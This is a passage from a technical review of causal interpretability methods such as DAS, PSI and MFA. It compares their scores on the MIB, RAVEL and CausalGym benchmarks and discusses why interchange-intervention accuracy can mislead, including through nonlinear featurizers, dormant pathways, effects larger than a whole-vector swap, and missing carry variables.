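Here γ is 1 if the base prompt asks about the targeted attribute. Otherwise γ is 0, and the answer should stay the same. The counterfactual prompt may not ask about the attribute, so PSI gets q(c) by prompting the model with a separate question about the city.

Training pairs each prompt with a random other one and adjusts the subspace to minimize

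KL(target ‖ reading after the swap) − log Z

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and Z is the total probability of the listed answers after the swap. The second term keeps the model from moving probability to unlisted answers. Muratore and Mathis use this term only for addition, where it helps the model write out a complete sum.

PSI still uses some labels on MIB. Like the published baselines, it trains only on prompts that the model answers correctly, and one of the candidate token positions in the multiple-choice tasks is the letter of the correct option. For indirect objects, its targets come from MIB's linear formula instead of the language model.

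### PSI against DAS

Muratore and Mathis ran PSI at every layer and every token position that MIB uses, which took 1,188 training runs. At each site they gave it a subspace of the same size as in the DAS baseline. Averaging their results over the variables and models in each task gives the following (in percent):

| Task | PSI, mean over layers | DAS, mean over layers | PSI, best layer | DAS, best layer |
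| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCQA | 85.8 | 84.5 | 96.7 | 96.0 |
| ARC (Easy) | 85.8 | 81.5 | 94.8 | 91.3 |
| Addition | 45.0 | 42.5 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| City attributes | 59.8 | 65.0 | 68.5 | 73.2 |

Outside the city attributes, PSI's best layer matches or beats DAS's best layer in 10 of 12 rows and is one point behind in the other two. PSI's largest leads in mean score are 7 points in Gemma and 9 in Llama, both for the answer token on ARC.

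On cities, PSI does worse than DAS for every attribute in both models. In Llama, it averages 64% for the continent, two points more than a random subspace of the same size and four less than DBM. The main reason is probably the quality of its targets. The list for cities contains the first token of every country, continent and language in the dataset, and the model spreads its probability widely over them. For the continent, the right value has the largest share on only 43.8% of prompts, whereas DAS always gets the right value as its target.

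PSI is also slightly worse than DAS on indirect objects. Its errors are 2.29 for the subject's position and 3.26 for the name, compared with 2.27 and 2.93 for the reproduced DAS.

The published DAS baselines had fewer training updates than PSI, so Muratore and Mathis retrained DAS with the same number of updates (768), training examples and batch sizes. They did this for the position variable on MCQA, at layer 17 of Gemma. Here are the accuracies, averaged over three runs:

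| Method and target | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| DAS, expected outputs from the causal model | 91.7 |
| PSI, ignoring the total probability of the listed answers | 90.2 |
| PSI, keeping that total as it was before the swap | 92.0 |
| PSI, making that total as large as possible | 89.0 |
| PSI's setup with only the model's top answer as the target | 88.6 |

Each test pair counts for 0.8 points, so the scores of DAS and the better versions of PSI differ by at most two pairs. Training on the model's own answers works about as well here as training on the correct ones.

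This is limited evidence that the two methods are equal in general. The published scores for this variable in Gemma were already level, at 93% for DAS and 92% for PSI at the best layer, so there was no gap for a larger training budget to close. Nobody has retrained DAS with PSI's budget on ARC, where the gaps are largest. If DAS caught up there, that would suggest PSI's lead came from its larger budget; otherwise, the model's full distribution would seem to be a better target.

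### What the ablations measure

At the same layer, Muratore and Mathis removed parts of MIB's supervision one at a time. In the earlier comparison of training pairs, shuffling the pairs lowered the score by 0.07 to 1.34 points, while using a smaller pool of counterfactual prompts lowered it by 5.63 points.

Training on all prompts, including those the model answers wrongly, lowered PSI's accuracy from 90.2% to 89.3% in Gemma and by 1.8 points in Qwen, though the unfiltered Qwen runs had a standard deviation of 3 points. Training on the unfiltered Gemma prompts with the official answers as targets gave 87.6%. On wrongly answered prompts, these targets train the subspace to carry a choice that the model didn't make.

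In the ARC experiment described earlier, the swap transferred the model's wrong choice in 86% of cases after training on the model's full answer distribution, and in 72% after training on official answers. Training on only the model's top answer gave 79.3%. Keeping the top answer's probability and spreading the rest evenly over the other letters gave 84.7%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from recording how confident the model is. Its confidence averages only 78% even on questions it gets right.

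PSI can also set a variable without a counterfactual prompt, which DAS can't do by itself. The researcher specifies a target reading, such as "all on the third option", and a small learned matrix converts the difference from the current reading into a change inside the subspace. On MCQA, this produced the requested answer 94.8% of the time in PSI's subspace, compared with 81.7% in one from DAS, 83.9% in one from PCA and 34.2% in a random one. Training PSI for both interchange and direct setting lowered interchange accuracy by 1.9 points, so its MIB scores come from runs without the joint training.

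### The newer methods side by side

City attributes in Llama are the only part of MIB for which all the newer methods have results. The table gives the mean over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. The MFA means are averages of its published layer scores.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orthogonal DAS variant (2025) | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Nonlinear DAS variant (2025) | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) |
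| MFA (2026) | 79 (82) | 59 (63) | 63 (67) |
| DAS, latest published | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| PSI (2026) | 64 (77) | 54 (63) | 60 (67) |
| Random subspace | 62 (62) | 51 (51) | 56 (57) |

The two variants from the shared task are clearly ahead. They beat DAS by 8 to 12 points on the mean, which is more than the 3 to 6 points by which DAS's scores changed between versions of MIB. MFA and DAS score about the same except on continents, where MFA's mean is higher.

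These rows still come from different procedures. The shared-task entries were scored through the leaderboard. The MFA scores are from the validation split, and Muratore and Mathis ran MIB's evaluator on PSI themselves, so neither method has a score from the private test. PSI's benchmark scores come from single runs, as MIB's own do. Using single runs hardly matters for a gap of 12 points, but it does matter for MFA's one-point lead over DAS on countries.

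The leaderboard doesn't resolve this either. Muratore and Mathis note that it had no entries for arithmetic at the time of their paper, although Arad and colleagues had reported a carry score of 53% for the orthogonal variant a year earlier. That is the only published carry result from the shared task, and no newer method has improved the carry score much. The best mean carry score in Llama is still the original DAS baseline's 54%, and the best in Gemma is PSI's 38%.

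## What a high or a low score shows

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) shows that swapping features at a site usually makes the language model answer as the high-level causal model predicts. The model may still not use the variable at that site when nobody intervenes. A method trained on the expected outputs may learn to produce them through a mechanism the model never uses on its own, and a more flexible featurizer makes this easier.

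### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there are no limits on the featurizer, we learn nothing about a network from a perfect IIA. For almost any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, there is a featurizer that makes the two agree on every swap. The proof needs five assumptions:

- There are countably many possible inputs, as there are with text.
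- In every layer, different inputs give different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the theorem holds because F⁻¹ can be as complicated as we like. A swap takes some coordinates from the base run and some from the counterfactual run, and F⁻¹ maps this mixture back to an activation. With no limit on its complexity, F⁻¹ can treat every mixture as a separate case and return an activation that produces the predicted answer, so the featurizer itself carries out the algorithm's computation.

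A featurizer that exists in theory might be impossible to learn in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some, using reversible neural networks. Their first task was to decide whether two comparisons, x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄, have the same truth value. With a linear featurizer like the one in DAS, the IIA for the two comparisons fell substantially in the last layer of a small three-layer network. With a nonlinear featurizer, it was nearly perfect in every layer. Even when the small network had random weights, the most complex featurizer reached an IIA of over 80%.

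The second task was to find a variable in Pythia models that records the order of the names in an indirect-object sentence. The search found it with perfect accuracy in models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model begins to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer featurizer had nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) from the start of training.

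These featurizers failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training sentences. Held-out data can thus expose this kind of false match if it differs enough from the training data.

The result matters for the two nonlinear entries in BlackboxNLP's shared task, which lead on MIB's city attributes. Their nonlinear steps are much simpler than an eight-layer network, so the theorem doesn't show that their gains are spurious. But a higher score is weaker evidence of a better localization when the featurizer is also more flexible. MIB's strictest split, with new names in the indirect-object task, would be a good test, but neither entry has results for it. Another good test would be to train the same featurizers on a Llama with random weights. Such a model contains no information about which continent Paris is on, so any success would come from the featurizer.

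A high score is more trustworthy when it comes from a linear featurizer than from a nonlinear one. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of linear featurizers rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy during training. But Sutter and colleagues note that IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so a linear featurizer may also learn part of the task itself.

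### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping activations along even a single direction can mislead. Their example is a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden values are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second value plus the third.

The first value changes with the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it disconnected. The second would affect the output, but it is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only the third value passes the input on. Here is what happens if we take the replacement from a run on 5 and put it into a run on 1:

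| Swap | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The whole vector | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected value with the dormant one. The two runs differ by 4 in the first value, and the swap spreads this difference over the first two values. The second value is now 2, which raises the output to 5, the right answer, even though the swap does not change the value that the network uses.

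Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in an MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. An MLP layer is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token's vector separately. This one has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values are disconnected from the output. Earlier work had found that the layer contributes little to the task of completing indirect-object sentences. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in these sentences, once in this layer and once in the residual stream just after it.

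The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100%, the model on average prefers neither name. Above 100%, it on average prefers the wrong one, which is the intended effect of the swap.

| Swap | MLP layer | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

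In the MLP layer, swapping the whole vector has almost no effect, but swapping along the direction has a considerable one, which depends mostly on the disconnected part. In the residual stream, removing the part that the main later heads don't read makes little difference. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider the residual-stream direction genuine. They also argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem because everything the model passes on at a token must go through it. This makes the problem less of a concern for RAVEL and MIB, which intervene mostly in the residual stream.

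### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, while GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time. They see the low rate as a failure to find anything, and add that their own studies routinely reach much higher accuracy.

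A benchmark that counts exact answers would have given this direction a very low score. But Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the answer in this task, so one that provides almost half of the effect matters even if it can't change the answer alone. They also tested facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, in the larger GPT-2 XL. The directions DAS found in that model did change the answer, although swapping the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. Low accuracy therefore won't always reveal such directions.

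Wu and colleagues also criticize the test for an illusion, which removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the effect survives. In the tiny network, they apply it to the third hidden value, which everyone agrees is genuine. This leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify the genuine direction as an illusion too.

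Their calculation depends on the length of the remaining vector. If we rescale it to length 1, as a swap along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 and the genuine direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because removing its disconnected part leaves a multiple of the same vector, (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the genuine one 20%. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network with or without rescaling, though it may still work in GPT-2, where the MLP layer has 768 outputs instead of one.

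The two sides also disagree about how to interpret a real case, where the direction found is in a layer that normally contributes nothing. Wu and colleagues would see it as an interesting fact about the network's latent structure, which may be right if we want to know what the network could do. But such a direction is the wrong answer for a benchmark meant to find where a model holds a variable.

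### CausalGym's score and control tasks

CausalGym uses a log odds ratio to measure how far an intervention moves a model's preference. If y_b is the word that fits the base sentence and y_c the one that fits the counterfactual sentence, the score for a pair is

log [ (p(y_b) / p(y_c)) × (p*(y_c) / p*(y_b)) ]

where p is the model's probability before the swap and p* its probability after it. Suppose the model favors "is" over "are" by 20 to 1 before the swap, and "are" over "is" by 2 to 1 afterwards. The score is log(20 × 2), or about 3.7. A swap with no effect scores 0. CausalGym takes each method's best token region at each layer, then averages over the layers.

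DAS has by far the highest scores. Arora and colleagues suspected that some of this came from its ability to teach the model new behavior, so they added control tasks with arbitrary answers. In a task about pronouns, for instance, they replaced "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give". A language model has no reason to connect a person's gender with these words, so success on the control shows what the method can force the model to do. They subtract the control score from the original one and call the result selectivity. These are the averages over all 29 tasks:

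| Pythia model | DAS, score | Probe, score | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

DAS no longer leads in models with 160 million parameters or more. From 1.4 billion parameters on, it is also less selective than simply taking the difference between the average activations of the two classes.

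By design, the control affects DAS more than the other methods. A probe only learns to separate the two classes, so it finds the same direction whatever words we attach to them. DAS trains on the new words and can find a new direction for them. Selectivity is therefore a useful warning about DAS, but it can't show how much of the effect at a particular site comes from the model rather than from DAS's training.

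### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz address this by comparing the effect of each learned intervention with the effect of swapping the whole vector at the same site. The whole-vector swap involves no training, so it can transfer only what the model has computed there. The movie-review result described earlier therefore looks odd, because one DAS direction had three times the effect of the whole vector that contains it.

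Let Δ = h_c − h_b be the difference between the counterfactual and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the log odds, which gives the direction in which the log odds rise fastest. To first order (that is, if the log odds change in proportion to the activation), swapping along a direction d of length 1 changes them by

(w · d)(d · Δ)

The effects of swapping along each of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to w · Δ, the effect of swapping everything. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the full swap only if the remaining directions together push the answer the other way.

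At a site with two dimensions, where Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), swapping everything raises the log odds by 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w raises them by 1.207, and swapping along the perpendicular direction lowers them by 0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the full swap because it also moves the activation along the second coordinate, where the two runs don't differ. It doesn't isolate the variable any better. If w is (0, 1) instead, swapping everything has no effect, but swapping along the halfway direction still raises the log odds by 0.5, which is another example of the dormant pathway.

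When all pairs share the same w, the largest possible effect of one direction, relative to the whole vector, is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between w and the average difference. Just before the output, on tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7°. At that angle, a single direction can have 3.3 times the effect of the whole vector. Makelov's tiny network has an angle of about 72°, which allows a factor of 2.1. A method that seeks the largest effect could push its output from 1 to about 9.3, when the counterfactual input would only give 5.

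### Changing only the training objective

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the expected answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared this with a squared-error loss whose target is the effect of replacing the whole input. They trained with both losses from the same starting directions, on 90 tasks in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

Just before the output, swapping the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. When trained with cross-entropy, DAS exceeded that effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where a single direction clearly could exceed it. The median effect was 1.64 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When trained with squared error, DAS typically came within about 3% of the target, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

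In tests on six small models, cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than swapping the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 earlier sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect even though swapping the whole vector had no clear positive effect, alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small. When the squared-error loss targeted the effect of replacing the whole input, DAS still exceeded the whole-vector swap at earlier sites, because one site normally provides only part of that effect. The excess disappeared when the loss targeted the effect of swapping the whole vector at that site.

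Much of the excess comes from changes in attention. Changing a token's vector along a learned direction can make later tokens attend more to that token, even when swapping the whole vector would not. Holding the attention weights fixed removed 58% of the total excess but left 90% of the total whole-vector effect.

The excess doesn't seem to come from other features in the whole vector, which could push the answer back and make the reference too low. In CausalGym's number-agreement tasks, the two sentences often differ in the noun itself as well as in whether it is singular or plural. Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that change only the number, and the excess was about the same.

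A direction that has more effect than the whole vector isn't necessarily wrong. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine has an effect of 140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole vector. The comparison measures how much of an effect the model produces by itself, and a direction in the right place can still exaggerate that effect.

### What this changes in CausalGym, RAVEL and MIB

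In CausalGym's published results, DAS scores a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as swapping the whole vector, depending on model size. The other methods rarely score higher than the whole-vector swap. DAS's advantage would be hard to explain if the score measured how well a method finds what the model computes, since swapping the whole vector copies everything.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also found a bug in CausalGym's released code that mixes up the token positions of the base and counterfactual sentences, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. They fixed the bug and reran these tasks on the five smallest models. The difference of averages rose from 58–78% of the whole-vector score to 96–98%, and the probes reached 96–100%. The published table therefore understates the simpler methods' scores, but DAS still beat every other method after the fix, at 1.9 to 3.7 times the whole-vector score.

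The excess can also affect where a variable seems to be. One CausalGym task compares "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" with the same sentence starting with "The". Only the first can continue with "any". By layers 6 to 8 of Pythia-1B, the model has already moved the information about the first word to later words, so swapping the first word's whole vector has at most 6% of the effect of replacing the input. DAS still finds a strong effect at the first word in these layers, so someone who looked only at those results would think the word still mattered there.

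RAVEL and most of MIB count right answers, which can completely hide when a method has a larger effect than swapping the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared accuracies in their own experiments, some of which used RAVEL's cities, but didn't recalculate either suite's published scores. Just before the output, cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than swapping the whole vector in 1,103 cases. Its accuracy was significantly higher in 555 of them. In another 317, both swaps gave the right answer for every pair, so accuracy couldn't show a difference.

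In their experiments, the expected answer is always the counterfactual input's own answer, but this isn't true of many pairs in RAVEL and MIB. For example, when both the letters and the position change in a multiple-choice question, DAS should score higher than swapping the whole vector, and a higher score suggests that it has separated the two variables. MIB's position-only pairs would be better for checking whether the effect is too large, because their expected answer is the counterfactual input's own. DAS already scores 100% on these pairs at one site in Gemma, so the check would have to use log odds.

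### What an average hides

A feature can also get a middling score because it holds something else that often gives the same answer. *Bucketing the Good Apples* has an example from a GPT-2 Small model fine-tuned to compute a logical formula,

(A and B) or C

where A, B and C are each true half of the time. The model is right in 99.7% of cases. At one site in layer 7, DAS found a feature for the final answer with an IIA of about 78%.

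The researchers then drew a graph with each input as a point, and connected two inputs if swapping the feature worked in both directions. They looked for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs were connected, and found two. "A and B" was always false in one group and always true in the other. Swaps within a group nearly always worked, while swaps between the groups often failed.

The feature evidently holds C rather than the final answer. When "A and B" is false, the final answer equals C, so those cases can't distinguish the two. The score is also consistent with this explanation. Swapping only C gives the wrong answer when C is false in the counterfactual input and "A and B" differs between the inputs. If A, B and C are independent, this happens in ½ × 2 × ¼ × ¾, or about 19%, of pairs. The expected IIA is then about 81%, close to the observed 78%. Leaving the model unchanged would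 score 53%, so a feature for the wrong variable can look quite successful.

Once the researchers added "A and B" to the causal model as a separate variable, DAS found that variable almost perfectly at another site. An imperfect score can therefore help us improve a causal model if we look at which pairs fail.

In MIB's carry results, DAS's best score in Llama is 65%. Half of the test pairs are random, and the other half are special pairs that can't separate the carry from the tens digit. If DAS gets all of the special pairs right, it must get only 30% of the random pairs right, while an intervention that does nothing gets about 50% of them right.

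### What a low score for the carry could mean

No published method has a convincing score for the carry in MIB. One explanation is that Llama and Gemma add without ever computing one.

A model can add without computing a carry. Sutter and colleagues cite *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), as evidence that networks don't encode everything linearly. Trigonometry can replace the carry if the numbers from 0 to 99 are spaced evenly around a circle, 3.6° apart. The number 17 is then at 61.2° and 25 is at 90°. Adding the angles gives 151.2°, which is the position of 42. This calculation doesn't involve checking whether 7 + 5 is ten or more. A researcher could still turn 42 into 32 by moving the angle back 36°, but that wouldn't reveal a carry, because the model wouldn't have one.

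The model may also have a carry that a linear method can't isolate. Suppose a site holds two numbers, p and q, each either 1 or −1, and the carry is 1 when they are equal. Suppose also that the model needs p for something else, so p must stay the same. Copying q from the counterfactual run gives the right carry only if p is the same in both runs, which happens half the time if p is random. No other single direction works for every pair either. A nonlinear featurizer with the coordinates p and p × q would work, because swapping p × q changes the carry without changing p. But if a nonlinear method did find a carry in Llama, Sutter's theorem would be a reason to doubt it.

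A method can also fail to find a variable that the network contains. In experiments with comparisons, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that copies the first input, x₁, into a variable. The IIA stayed around 50% with every featurizer, including the nonlinear one. Further experiments suggested that the network contained x₁ and that the featurizer was too small to extract it. The carry baselines in MIB had a limited search over settings, so they could also have missed a variable that was present.

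Finally, the carry could be in more than one place. In the movie review used by Tanyel and Ayvaz, the sentiment depends on both an adjective and a verb. Swapping either word's vector in an early layer moves the answer only about half as far as swapping the whole layer. MIB intervenes at one token at a time and counts exact answers, so a variable spread over two tokens could get a low score at both. Makelov and colleagues mention the related problem that normally inactive backup components can take over after an intervention and restore the original answer.

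We can't determine from MIB which of these explanations is right, because nobody knows how Llama or Gemma adds. RAVEL has the same problem with attributes that no method can separate. Training a small network on a known formula doesn't fully solve the problem, because the network could compute a different formula that always gives the same answer. The network in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, for example, could have computed "(A or C) and (B or C)" instead of the intended formula. Other researchers have compiled or trained networks to follow a particular algorithm, so they know the right variables in advance. For addition, researchers could build one network that carries and another that doesn't, then run every method on both to measure how often it misses a real carry and how often it finds one that isn't there.
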